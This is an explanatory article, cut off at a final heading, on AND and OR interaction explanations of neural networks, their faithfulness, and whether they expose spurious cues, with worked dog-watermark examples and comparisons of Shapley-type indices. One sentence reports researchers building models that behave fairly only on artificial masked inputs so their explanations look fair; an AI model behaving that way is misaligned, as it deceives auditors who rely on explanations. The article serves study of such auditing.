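# Interaction-based explanations of neural networks: their faithfulness, and whether explanations reveal spurious patterns

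## What is an interaction-based explanation, and what should it reveal?

An interaction-based explanation writes one output of a neural network as a sum of numerical effects, each belonging to a group of input features acting together. The features are usually patches for an image, and words or phrases for a sentence. Feature attribution, the more familiar kind of explanation, scores features one at a time, and researchers draw the scores for an image as a heatmap. People use both kinds of explanation because a network can have a good test score and still rely on something unrelated to the task. Much of the theory of interactions comes from a single group, Quanshi Zhang's at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, so independent checks of it are especially important.

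### From an image to a table of numbers

An image classifier takes in a grid of pixel values and returns a raw score, or logit, for each class, and these logits are then converted into probabilities that add up to one. Explaining an output requires first choosing a single number to explain, usually the logit of one class or its log odds, log(p/(1−p)), where p is the probability of that class. The log odds are 0 when p is 0.5, about 2.2 when p is 0.9 and about 4.6 when p is 0.99. Because they have no upper limit, they suit an explanation that adds up contributions.

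The next step is to measure how that number changes when part of the image is missing. A standard classifier cannot take an image with a hole in it, so the experimenter fills the hole with a neutral baseline value, such as black, a blur or an average colour. The result is a masked input. In *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026) instead masked an early layer's feature map, the grid of intermediate values that the network computes from the image. They divided the map into 5 × 5 blocks, picked the ten with the largest average activation, and masked a block by replacing it with a fixed baseline vector. Ten blocks, each either present or masked, give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 versions of one image. The network returns a log odds for each version, and the interactions are computed only from these 1,024 values.

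*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar et al., 2020) points out that masking some features while keeping others produces inputs unlike anything in the training data. The model has to extrapolate to these inputs, so the explanation depends on how it extrapolates. The paper cites researchers who built models that discriminated on ordinary data but behaved differently on the artificial inputs, so their explanations looked fair.

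### What separate scores lose

A feature attribution gives each feature a signed score. Most methods aim for scores that add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for the baseline, according to the survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026). The best-studied scheme is the Shapley value, from cooperative game theory. All features start masked and are unmasked one at a time. A feature's score is the change in the output when that feature is unmasked, averaged over all possible orders.

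For the function f = x₁·x₂ at the point (1, 1), with 0 as the baseline, neither feature changes the output alone. Whichever feature is added second raises the output from 0 to 1, and each is added second in half the orderings, so each scores ½. Sarpong and Commey use the same example and get the same scores from Integrated Gradients, which adds up the function's slope along a straight line from baseline to input.

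This is fine as bookkeeping, but a problem appears when we compare the product of the two features with their average and with the larger of the two.

| Function | Both present | Only x₁ present | Only x₂ present | Both masked | Shapley scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁·x₂ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | ½, ½ |
| (x₁ + x₂)/2 | 1 | ½ | ½ | 0 | ½, ½ |
| max(x₁, x₂) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | ½, ½ |

If someone covers up x₁, the product falls to zero, the average drops by half, and the maximum doesn't change. The scores are identical in all three cases, so nobody could tell from them which will happen.

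Interactions distinguish the product, the average and the maximum. For the product, the whole effect of 1 belongs to the pair {x₁, x₂}, and neither feature has an effect by itself. This is an AND interaction, which counts only when every feature in the set is present. For the average, each feature has an effect of ½ and the pair has none. For the maximum, there is a single OR interaction with an effect of 1, which counts when at least one of its features is present. The order of an interaction is the number of features in it, so the pair has order 2.

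Shapley values lose more information when a function mixes joint and separate effects. *Shapley Sets* (2023) gives the example of x₁ + 2·x₂·x₃ at (1, 1, 1), where the features are independent with mean zero. All three features get the same Shapley value, although changing x₂ or x₃ has twice the impact of changing x₁. Kumar and colleagues prove more generally that in a product of independent features centred on zero, every feature gets an equal share of the output, even if one feature's value is much larger than the others.

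*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) includes a lending example that shows why it could matter whether an explanation reports interactions. US lenders who turn down an applicant must give the principal reasons. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit raise the log odds of default by 4, but only when they occur together, while a past delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each on its own. The Shapley value assigns 2 each to the short history and the heavy use, so a notice that lists two reasons would list the delinquency and the inquiries. Yet correcting either the short history or the heavy use would lower the log odds by 4, more than correcting either of the listed reasons.

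The Shapley value is still a valid way to share out credit, but people often read it as an answer to a different question. Interactions have some of the same difficulties, because they also need a baseline. When Sarpong and Commey move the baseline in the product example from (0, 0) to (1, 0), Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x₂, the only feature that differs from the baseline. The pair interaction disappears under the same move. Whether two features "act together" therefore depends partly on the baseline values the experimenter chooses.

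### Spurious cues and overfitted patterns

Users most often hope to catch spurious cues, which are features that correlate with the label in the data but are not what the task is about. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) describes a well-known case in which a classifier detected pneumonia in chest X-rays from a number of hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from other hospitals. It had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token on that hospital's scans. Pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others, so the classifier could predict it reasonably well from the hospital alone.

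An overfitted pattern, by contrast, is one that the network learns from particular training examples and that does not carry over to new data. Suppose three training X-rays, all from patients with pneumonia, happen to have the same scratch, and the network learns to treat that scratch as a sign of pneumonia. The network then classifies those three scans correctly, but in new scans, even from the same hospitals, the scratch is either absent or unrelated to the disease.

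The two differ in how they affect the score on an ordinary test set. Researchers usually split their data at random, so the test images come from the same source as the training images. The metal token is also on the test scans and still predicts the label there, so relying on it *raises* the test score, while relying on the scratch does not. Geirhos and colleagues similarly distinguish overfitting features, which fail on test data from the same distribution, from shortcut features (their name for spurious cues), which work on that data but fail on data that differs systematically. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons in images where stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left. The network learned the location. Test images with the same layout could not have revealed this, since a rule based on shape, location or the number of white pixels would work equally well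 on them. When the experimenters broke the link between location and class, performance fell to the level of guessing.

An explanation can therefore add more when the problem is a spurious cue than when it is overfitting. A gap between training and test accuracy already warns of overfitting, though it doesn't show which pattern is responsible. A spurious cue produces no such gap, so an explanation may be one of the few sources of warning before the model is used on data from elsewhere. Evidence that a measure detects overfitting is also not yet evidence that it detects spurious cues.

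*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that the field still has no unified formal definition of a shortcut feature. Researchers do agree that such a feature is easy to learn and seems to do well on standard test sets. Geirhos and colleagues concede that which solution counts as the intended one is "in the eye of the beholder". A calculation on the network alone therefore cannot label a cue spurious. In the pneumonia example, an explanation can at best show that the token affects the output, and a person who knows what pneumonia looks like has to judge that it shouldn't.

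### Faithfulness, and how many things it means

For that to work, the explanation has to be faithful, meaning that it agrees with what the model actually computes. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. In the X-ray case, a heatmap that highlights the lungs looks right to a radiologist. If the network relies on the token, that heatmap is plausible but unfaithful, and it does harm by reassuring people about a model that will fail at the next hospital. A heatmap that highlights the corner of the scan may be faithful even though it looks like a malfunction.

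Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that a test of faithfulness should not involve human judgement of an explanation's quality, because anyone who could see whether the explanation matched the model would already understand the model. They also reject better user performance as evidence, using the example of an imagined system whose heatmap marks random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with this system because the sensible-looking heatmaps accompany correct answers, but the marked words are unrelated to how the model reached its answers. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) also warns that persuasive but unfaithful explanations of language models can obscure spurious correlations.

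Even when separated from plausibility, faithfulness is not one clear property. Shanklin and colleagues compared eight published criteria for the faithfulness of attributions and of selected subsets of features. Some criteria concern whether the scores match the changes in output when features change. Others concern whether disturbing the top-ranked features changes the output, whether those features are enough to support the output, or whether the output stays the same when everything else changes.

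These criteria can contradict one another about the same explanation. Shanklin and colleagues prove it with a model of four on-or-off features whose output is 20 when all four are on. Switching off one feature at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1. They then rate three attributions of that output:

| Scores for the four features | Error in predicting single-feature changes (lower is better) | Output lost when only the top two features remain (lower is better) | Output lost when the top two features go (higher is better) |
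|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

A different attribution scores best on each criterion. The attribution that predicts every single-feature change perfectly scores worst on the other two criteria, because its top two features support very little of the output without the other two features. This constructed case shows that such reversals are possible, but not how common they are. The conflict involves no measurement error, so more careful measurement would not remove it. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the word "faithful" does not specify what an explanation claims about the model, and that people have to decide this based on what they want the explanation for.

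Their analysis does not cover interactions, and its grouping does not carry over as it stands. For interactions, three relations between explanation and model are worth keeping apart:

- *Reproducing outputs.* The effects add up to the network's own number, on the original image and on its masked versions.
- *Identifying what the model relies on.* If the network reads the token, the token turns up in the effects that matter.
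- *Predicting what the model does when the input changes.* Here the changes are real ones, such as a scan from a hospital that uses no token, and not only a patch of baseline values.

Zhang and colleagues use "faithfulness" to mean reproduction together with conciseness, which requires that a small number of effects be enough. They also grant that the explanation is not fully equivalent to the function the network computes. In their set-up, an explanation can achieve reproduction without identification. They mask ten of the twenty-five blocks and leave the other fifteen visible. If the metal token sat in one of those fifteen, it would be present in all 1,024 versions of the scan. The interactions could then match all 1,024 outputs even though no interaction included the token.

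Choosing the blocks differently could in principle close that gap. A harder problem is that effects with opposite signs can cancel. If one effect is +3 and another is −3, a person who looks only at the total, or at a heatmap built from totals, sees nothing unusual. Can cancelling effects hide a spurious cue or an overfitted pattern behind a normal-looking output? A more practical question is whether explanations help people find faults at all. Experimenters can test this by planting a known artefact in the training images, training a network to rely on it, and checking whether a heatmap, a set of interactions or any other explanation leads a user to the artefact.

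## How is an output split into AND and OR interactions?

The calculation starts from the network's output for every masked version of one input. Let N be the set of all n features, and let v(B) be the output when the features in B are visible and the rest are masked, meaning set to their baseline values. Then v(N) is the output for the unmasked input, and v(∅) is the output when every feature is masked. AND and OR interactions are both sums of these outputs with plus and minus signs, but they differ in which outputs they include.

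### AND interactions

The effect of a single feature is v({1}) − v(∅), the change in the output when that feature alone becomes visible. Two features together may do more or less than their separate effects add up to, and the difference is their interaction:

I({1, 2}) = v({1, 2}) − v({1}) − v({2}) + v(∅)

The last term corrects a double subtraction, because v({1}) and v({2}) each already include the fully masked output. Larger sets follow the same pattern, which mathematicians call inclusion and exclusion. For any set A,

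I(A) = Σ (−1)^(|A|−|B|) · v(B), summed over all subsets B of A

where |A| is the number of features in A. The subsets include A itself and the empty set. An output has a plus sign if B lacks an even number of A's features, and a minus sign if it lacks an odd number. The same result comes from working upwards from the smallest sets: I(A) is v(A) minus the interactions of all the smaller subsets of A, with I(∅) = v(∅) as the first of them.

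*Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates an AND interaction with a photograph of a dog. When the patches showing the nose, tongue and cheek are all visible, they form a snout and push the output towards "dog". Masking any one of them removes the effect. *Defining and Extracting Generalizable Interaction Primitives from DNNs* (Chen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "raining cats and dogs", which means heavy rain only if all four words are present.

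The all-or-nothing behaviour comes from how the interactions are defined, and the network's own response can be more gradual. If the network still responds somewhat to a nose and a cheek when the tongue is covered, the formula assigns that response to the nose-cheek pair and only the remainder to the trio.

The next example is a watermarked photograph of a dog, with the ear E, the snout S and the watermark W as its three features. The output v is the log odds of "dog", shifted so that the fully masked image scores 0. The outputs in the second column of the table are invented, and the other two columns follow from them.

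| Visible features | Output | Interaction of exactly this set | Sum of the interactions of all its subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| S | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| W | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| E, S | 4 | 4 − 1 − 1 = 2 | 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 |
| E, W | 3 | 3 − 1 − 2 = 0 | 1 + 2 + 0 = 3 |
| S, W | 3 | 3 − 1 − 2 = 0 | 1 + 2 + 0 = 3 |
| E, S, W | 4 | 4 − (4 + 3 + 3) + (1 + 1 + 2) = −2 | 1 + 1 + 2 + 2 + 0 + 0 − 2 = 4 |

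The ear and the snout are worth 1 each, and together they add a further 2. The watermark is worth 2 by itself. Its interaction with the ear or the snout alone is 0, meaning that the two effects just add. With all three visible, the output is 4, but the effects of the smaller sets add up to 6, so the three-way interaction has to be −2. Negative effects like this one could hide a cue's influence.

### Why the sums always match

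The last column of the table reproduces the second, and this would happen with any outputs. For every set M of visible features, the interactions of all the subsets of M add up to v(M). Papers from Zhang's group call this property universal matching. The proof begins by substituting the formula for I(A) and collecting the terms that contain the same output v(B):

Σ I(A) over all A ⊆ M = Σ v(B) · c(B) over all B ⊆ M

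The coefficient c(B) is the sum of the signs (−1)^(|A|−|B|) over all sets A that contain B and lie within M. If B = M, the only such set is M itself, so c(B) = 1. If B is smaller than M, some feature is in M but not in B, and the sets A can be grouped into pairs that differ only in that feature. The two signs in each pair are opposite, so c(B) = 0 for every B smaller than M, which leaves only v(M). Ren and colleagues reach the same result by counting the sets of each size with binomial coefficients.

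No other AND effects would match the network's outputs. The fully masked output fixes I(∅). Each output with one visible feature then fixes that feature's effect, and so on up to the full set. *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs* (2021) proves this uniqueness by induction on the size of the set.

Both arguments hold for any list of 2ⁿ numbers, whether or not a trained network produced it, so matching the outputs is weaker evidence about a network than it may sound. The match also covers only the masked versions of one input, and a second photograph has its own outputs and interactions.

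### OR interactions

Features can also be substitutes for each other. In the sentence "I think this movie is boring and disappointing", either adjective is enough to make the verdict negative, as Li and Zhang (2023), in *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs*, point out. In the dog photograph that Ren and colleagues use, two spotty patches play the same role, because one of them is enough to show a speckled coat. The formula for an OR interaction is

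J(A) = −Σ (−1)^(|A|−|B|) · v(N∖B), summed over all subsets B of A

where N∖B means every feature except those in B. This is the AND formula with the masked and visible states swapped. The minus sign in front is there because the formula now measures what disappears when features are masked.

For a single feature, J({1}) = v(N) − v(N∖{1}), the drop in the output when that feature alone is masked in the complete input. The AND effect of the same feature measures how much it adds to a fully masked input. These can be very different. The watermark has an AND effect of 2 and an OR effect of 4 − 4 = 0. Here are all the effects for the dog, calculated first with AND interactions only and then with OR interactions only:

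| | E | S | W | ES | EW | SW | ESW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND only | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| OR only | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | −2 |

OR interactions also match every output. The output v(M) equals v(∅) plus the effects of all sets that share at least one feature with M. If only the watermark is visible, those sets are W, EW, SW and ESW, and their effects add up to 0 + 2 + 2 − 2 = 2, the correct total.

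The proof reuses the one for AND interactions with the two states swapped, which shows that v(M) is v(N) minus the effects of every set that is entirely masked. When nothing is visible, every set is masked, so v(∅) is v(N) minus all the effects. The difference between v(M) and v(∅) is therefore the sum of the effects of all sets with at least one visible feature.

### Fitting both kinds at once

Either kind of interaction can reproduce every output on its own, so the reason to use both is to get a shorter explanation. For features that are 0 or 1, x₁ OR x₂ equals x₁ + x₂ − x₁·x₂, so one OR effect takes three AND effects, one of them negative. An OR among k features takes 2ᵏ − 1 AND effects, so five features take 31, of which 15 are negative. A negative AND effect may therefore mean only that two features are redundant.

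Chen and colleagues give a toy function made of three AND relations and one OR relation. It needs four effects if both kinds are available and six if only AND effects are. They argue that the representations in real networks are too complex for either kind alone to explain faithfully. The combined method has four steps:

1. Run the network on all 2ⁿ masked versions of the input and record each output v(M).
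2. Split every output into an AND part, ½v(M) + γ(M), and an OR part, ½v(M) − γ(M). There is one adjustable number γ(M) for each masked version.
3. Apply the AND formula to the AND parts and the OR formula to the OR parts. The fully masked output goes entirely to the AND side.
4. Choose the γ values that make the total absolute size of all the effects, Σ|I(A)| + Σ|J(A)|, as small as possible.

Matching holds for any γ values because the AND effects reproduce the AND parts, the OR effects reproduce the OR parts, and the two parts add up to v(M). The total in the fourth step is an L1 penalty, as in lasso regression, which tends to push many effects to exactly zero. A penalty on the squared effects would usually leave many of them small but nonzero.

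The maximum of two on-or-off features illustrates the penalty. Its output is 0 when both features are masked and 1 in the other three versions of the input. With γ = 0 everywhere, the AND effects are ½, ½ and −½ and the pair has an OR effect of ½, so the absolute values total 2. Setting γ to ½ for the three versions with an output of 1 puts everything on the AND side, where the effects are 1, 1 and −1 and the total is 3. Setting it to −½ for those versions leaves a single OR effect of 1. No other choice gives a smaller total, since the effects have to add up to the full output of 1.

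In the dog example, the penalty doesn't determine the split. The absolute effects add up to 8 in both the AND-only and OR-only rows of the table, and no mixture gets below 8, though some equal it. So in one fit the watermark could have an effect of 2 by itself, while in another with the same penalty it could have an effect only jointly with the ear and the snout.

Ties like this are possible because the effects change linearly with γ. The total then has no false minimum where an optimiser could get stuck, but different values of γ can give the same lowest total. The uniqueness of the AND effects does not carry over to the combined model. Chen and colleagues got different interactions for the same sentence when they started γ from different values.

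### Allowing for noise

High-order interactions magnify small irregularities in the network's outputs. An AND interaction of order k adds and subtracts 2ᵏ outputs. Ren and colleagues show that if each output has independent noise with variance σ², the interaction's noise has variance 2ᵏ·σ². At order 10, the typical error is 32 times that of a single output.

For this reason the fit usually doesn't have to match exactly. Before the split in the second step, it subtracts a small correction from each output, and the optimiser chooses these corrections together with γ to make the penalty as small as possible. Li and Zhang suggest limiting each correction to 5% of |v(N) − v(∅)|, the change between the fully masked and the complete input, while Ren and colleagues use 2%. (The appendix of the latter paper prints a plus sign before γ in both parts. The minus sign in its main text is correct, since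 otherwise the parts wouldn't add up to the output.)

Zhang and colleagues (2026) write the same problem without γ. They look for the AND and OR effects with the smallest total absolute value that keep every rebuilt output within ε of the network's output. They set ε to 2% of |v(N) − v(∅)|, averaged over inputs.

The 2% limit is strict for low-order interactions. With the split held fixed and every output on the AND side, the effect of a single feature depends on two outputs, so it can shift by at most 4% of that average change. An interaction of order 10 depends on 1,024 outputs, so its effect could shift by about 20 times the average change if every correction pushed it in the same direction. That is an extreme case, but it means that even an excellent match on the outputs leaves the highest-order effects only loosely determined.

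### From an image to ten features

The formulas apply to a set of features that researchers must first choose. Zhang and colleagues tested four ImageNet classifiers, VGG-16 and three ResNets, and used 25 equal blocks of an early feature map as the features to mask. In VGG-16, the map has 112 × 112 positions, so they left out one row or column at each edge to get blocks of 22 × 22. In the ResNets, it has 56 × 56 positions, so they left out three at each edge to get blocks of 10 × 10.

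The experimenters mask only the ten most active blocks, using a baseline vector with one fixed value for each channel of the map. The other fifteen blocks stay visible, and presumably so do the strips at the edges. The ten blocks cover about 39% of the map in VGG-16 and 32% in the ResNets, so v(∅) is the output when more than 60% of the map is still intact, even with all ten masked.

In the dog example, suppose the watermark is in one of the blocks that stay visible. This leaves four outputs: 2 with the ear and snout masked, 3 with either one visible, and 4 with both. The ear and the snout still have effects of 1 each, but their interaction is now 4 − 3 − 3 + 2 = 0 instead of 2, although the network and the photograph are the same. When a feature is always visible, its interactions with other features are counted as interactions among those other features alone, so the pair ES now has 2 from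 itself and −2 from ESW.

Large blocks can cause a similar problem. If the snout and the watermark are in the same block, the ear has an effect of 1, the shared block has 3 and the pair has 0. The network then appears to only add two pieces of evidence. A matching test would not reveal the problem in either case.

Earlier papers from the group chose the blocks differently. Ren and colleagues took ten patches at random. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions*, divided the map into 8 × 8 blocks for most of their image networks, drew ten at random from the central 6 × 6 and used zero as the baseline. A watermark confined to the outermost blocks could therefore never have been a feature. This hardly matters for studying overfitting, which was their purpose, but it would matter a great deal in a search for spurious cues.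 Choosing the most active blocks could also miss a faint mark, because strong activation in an early layer often reflects contrast and edges, and such a mark may have little of either.

Zhang and colleagues call an interaction salient if its absolute effect exceeds a threshold ε, which also limits the matching error. If masking the ten blocks changes the log odds by 5 on average, ε is 0.1. An effect of 0.1 can move a probability from 0.5 to about 0.525.

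The threshold for counting an effect as salient has also varied. Ren and colleagues used 3% of the average change in the output, and Li and Zhang (2023), in *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*, used 5% of the largest effect in the same input, so their cutoff varies between inputs. Counts of salient interactions from different papers are therefore not directly comparable. The exact matching result applies to the full set of effects. The match is approximate when only the salient ones are used, so the claim that a few of them are enough needs separate evidence.

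### The cost of 2ⁿ runs

Each additional feature doubles the number of times the network has to run. Ten features need 1,024 runs per input, thirteen need 8,192, and all 25 blocks of the grid would need about 33.5 million, which Zhang and colleagues call computationally intractable. In a separate check that required average outputs over the whole grid, they reduced the 25 blocks to thirteen features by joining neighbouring blocks into twelve pairs and leaving one block by itself.

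The fitting problem grows at the same rate, since each masked version has its own γ. With ten features, the optimiser adjusts 1,024 values of γ, which determine about 2,000 effects. Cheng and colleagues report that computing all the interactions of one input takes 35 to 40 seconds. If the time grew only in proportion to the number of masked versions, an image with 25 features would take about two weeks.

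So the method can't begin with individual pixels. Researchers have to choose a small number of large features, and for text they often do this by hand. For example, Zhang and colleagues selected meaningful words and phrases from each prompt for the language models they tested. These choices determine which interactions the method can find.

### From bargaining theory to neural networks

The economist John Harsanyi introduced the AND formula in 1963 in a model of bargaining, and the AND effect is still called the Harsanyi dividend. In his model, players take the place of features, and v(B) is what the players in group B can secure by working together. The dividend of B is the part of v(B) that the smaller groups within it do not account for. The Shapley value divides each dividend equally among the group's members.

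In 2021, *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs* applied the dividend to neural networks, treating input features as the players and the output for a masked input as the worth of a group. The technical note by Li and Zhang, which summarises techniques from a paper on a network that plays Go, describes the split into AND and OR parts. *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives* (Ren, Gao and colleagues, 2023) sets out conditions under which only a small share of the effects should be salient.

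These papers used the same AND formula but gave what it measures more ambitious names over time. The 2021 paper called the sets causal patterns, and later ones called them symbolic concepts, interaction primitives and symbolic patterns. Li and Zhang were more careful in their paper on symbolic concepts, warning that the effects might be "just a mathematical transformation" that guarantees the sum, and that the theory did not show that a salient set of features was a concept the network had learned.

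## How do other interaction methods divide the same output?

Most other interaction methods start from the same masked outputs and redistribute the same AND interactions under different rules. They exist because the full list has 2ⁿ entries, and most readers want to see only single features and perhaps pairs. A method that gives a shorter list needs a rule for handling the higher-order effects left off it. Gevaert and Saeys (2024) generalise this in *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition*, proving that, under mild conditions, any attribution method that works by removing features is determined by which behaviour of the model it explains, how it breaks the function into a sum, and which coefficients it uses to recombine the terms. This includes methods not designed with game theory in mind, such as occlusion, which masks one patch at a time.

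In the watermarked dog example, the AND effects were 1 for E, 1 for S, 2 for W, 2 for ES, 0 for the other two pairs and −2 for all three features together. An explanation that includes only single features and pairs has to assign the −2 to single features, pairs or both.

### Sharing everything among single features

In symbols, the Shapley value's equal split of the AND interactions is

φ(i) = Σ I(A)/|A|, summed over all sets A that contain feature i

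The ear and the snout each get 1 + 2/2 − 2/3 = 4/3, and the watermark gets 2 − 2/3 = 4/3. The scores add up to the output of 4. A heatmap would colour all three features alike, although the watermark alone has twice the effect of the ear alone.

The Shapley value is the only way of scoring features that meets four requirements. The scores must add up to the change in output (efficiency), interchangeable features must score the same (symmetry), the scores for a sum of two models must be the sums of their scores (linearity), and a feature that never changes the output must score zero (dummy). All four extend naturally to pairs and larger sets, but *Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) explains that the extended requirements no longer determine a single answer. The pairwise methods add different requirements, and one method drops one of the four.

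### Sharing among features and pairs

Guillermo Owen proposed the Shapley interaction index for pairs in 1972, and Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens extended it to larger sets in 1999. It replaces efficiency with a recursive rule. The interaction of two features is the Shapley value of one when the other is always present, minus its Shapley value when the other is always absent. The ear's Shapley value is 2 if the snout is always visible and 1 if the snout is always masked, so the pair ES gets 1. The general formula is

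SII(A) = Σ [|T|! · (n−|T|−|A|)! / (n−|A|+1)!] · Δ_A v(T), summed over all sets T that share no feature with A

where Δ_A v(T) is the AND formula for A, calculated with the features in T already visible. For ES, this interaction is 2 while the watermark is masked and 0 once it is visible. Both cases have weight ½, which again gives 1.

In terms of AND interactions, the score for A includes I(T)/(|T|−|A|+1) from each larger set T that contains it, so every pair receives half of the −2. But the Shapley values of the single features already include the −2, and the scores for features and pairs add up to 3, not 4. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, criticise the index for this mismatch. They also note that, in a majority vote among three features, it gives 0 to every pair and −2 to the trio, even though any two votes are enough to win.

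Their own Shapley-Taylor index restores efficiency. The user chooses a maximum order k. Sets smaller than k keep their AND interactions unchanged, and sets of size k absorb everything of higher order:

ST(A) = (k/n) · Σ Δ_A v(T) / C(n−1, |T|), for |A| = k, summed over the same sets T

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With k = 2, the pair ES gets (2/3) · (2/1 + 0/2) = 4/3. This differs from the older Shapley interaction index, as we can see if the features become visible in a random order. The older index treats E and S as a single unit, and the watermark comes before that unit half the time. Shapley-Taylor keeps them separate and measures their interaction given only the features that come before both. The watermark comes before both in a third of the orders, so the average is ⅔ · 2 + ⅓ · 0 = 4/3. Each pair gets a third of the −2, and the single features stay at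 1, 1 and 2.

Tsai and colleagues object that Shapley-Taylor's lower-order scores depend only on the model's outputs when all or nearly all features are masked. In their example, eleven people work on a task that needs at least two of them. Each person adds 1 to the payoff, and friction within each pair subtracts 0.2. A person alone earns 0, and the full group earns 11 − 55 · 0.2 = 0, so second-order Shapley-Taylor gives 0 to every person and every pair. Faith-Shap gives 0.95 to each person and −0.191 to each pair, close to the 1 and −0.2 used to build the example.

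Faith-Shap gets there by regression. It looks for the scores up to order ℓ that come closest to rebuilding every masked output, by minimising

Σ μ(B) · (v(B) − Σ F(A))², where the inner sum runs over all A ⊆ B with at most ℓ features

The weight μ(B) is proportional to (n−1)/(C(n, |B|) · |B| · (n−|B|)), and the fully masked and complete inputs have to match exactly. Tsai and colleagues prove that no other index defined by such a regression satisfies all four extended requirements. Their solution is the AND interaction plus a correction for the sets that are too large to show:

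F(A) = I(A) + (−1)^(ℓ−|A|) · [|A|/(ℓ+|A|)] · C(ℓ, |A|) · Σ [C(|T|−1, ℓ)/C(|T|+ℓ−1, ℓ+|A|)] · I(T)

where T runs over the sets that contain A and have more than ℓ features. In the dog example with ℓ = 2, the correction is ½ · (−2) = −1 for each pair and −⅔ · ¼ · (−2) = +⅓ for each feature. The pair ES therefore gets 1. The scores miss each of the six partly masked outputs by ⅓. Second-order Shapley-Taylor gets the three one-feature outputs exactly right and misses the three two-feature outputs by ⅔, so its total squared error is twice as large.

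Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, connect the short lists with the full one. Their n-Shapley values are a family of explanations of increasing order, written here as k because n already stands for the number of features. At k = 1 they are the Shapley values, and at the highest order they are a full decomposition of the output. The sets of size k take their Shapley interaction index, and each step up in order corrects the smaller sets:

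Φₖ(A) = Φₖ₋₁(A) + B(k−|A|) · Σ SII(T), summed over all sets T of size k that contain A

The coefficients are Bernoulli numbers, starting with B(1) = −½ and B(2) = 1/6. At k = 2, the watermark's score is 4/3 − ½ · (−1 − 1) = 7/3. At k = 3, it is 7/3 + (1/6) · (−2) = 2, which is its AND effect again. The other scores also return to their AND effects at k = 3.

| Method | E | S | W | ES | EW | SW | Total | What happens to the −2 |
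|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 4/3 | 4/3 | 4/3 | | | | 4 | −2/3 to each feature |
| Shapley interaction index | 4/3 | 4/3 | 4/3 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 3 | −2/3 to each feature and −1 to each pair |
| Shapley-Taylor, order 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4/3 | −2/3 | −2/3 | 4 | −2/3 to each pair |
| Faith-Shap, order 2 | 4/3 | 4/3 | 7/3 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 4 | +1/3 to each feature and −1 to each pair |
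| n-Shapley values, order 2 | 4/3 | 4/3 | 7/3 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 4 | +1/3 to each feature and −1 to each pair |

The last two rows agree only because there are three features. A fourth-order effect of 1 would add 3/10 to each pair under Faith-Shap and 1/3 under second-order n-Shapley values.

(Dhamdhere and colleagues discuss the same correction for the function x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + c·x₁x₂x₃. They print the corrected effect of each feature as 1 − c/3, but their definition gives 1 − c/6, which is also the value that makes the total come out at 3 + c.)

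All four pairwise methods give EW a negative score, which comes entirely from the three-way effect. When the snout is masked, the effects of the ear and the watermark add, but a reader who saw only the scores would probably conclude that the two partly replace each other. None of these second-order lists can distinguish this network from one that has real conflicts between pairs and no three-way effect. A list that also included the three-way effect could distinguish them, and so could the eight outputs.

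A negative score for a pair is ambiguous even when there are only two features. Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, points out that an OR function with both inputs on and an AND function with one input off can have the same pairwise value. For the AND function, suppose x₁ is on, x₂ is off, and the baseline is the reverse. The function returns 1 only when x₁ takes its observed value and x₂ its baseline value, so the interaction is 0 − 1 − 0 + 0 = −1. For the OR function with a baseline of zeros, it is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. The features are substitutes in the OR case, while in the AND case one has switched the other off. On Oh's synthetic tabular tests, interaction values alone never separated the two mechanisms, whereas labels that also used each feature's effect alone and in context were right about three quarters of the time. The combined AND–OR fit also separates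 them, at least in this small example, because the OR function needs a single effect of 1 and the switched-off AND needs effects with a total absolute size of at least 2.

### Two methods built differently

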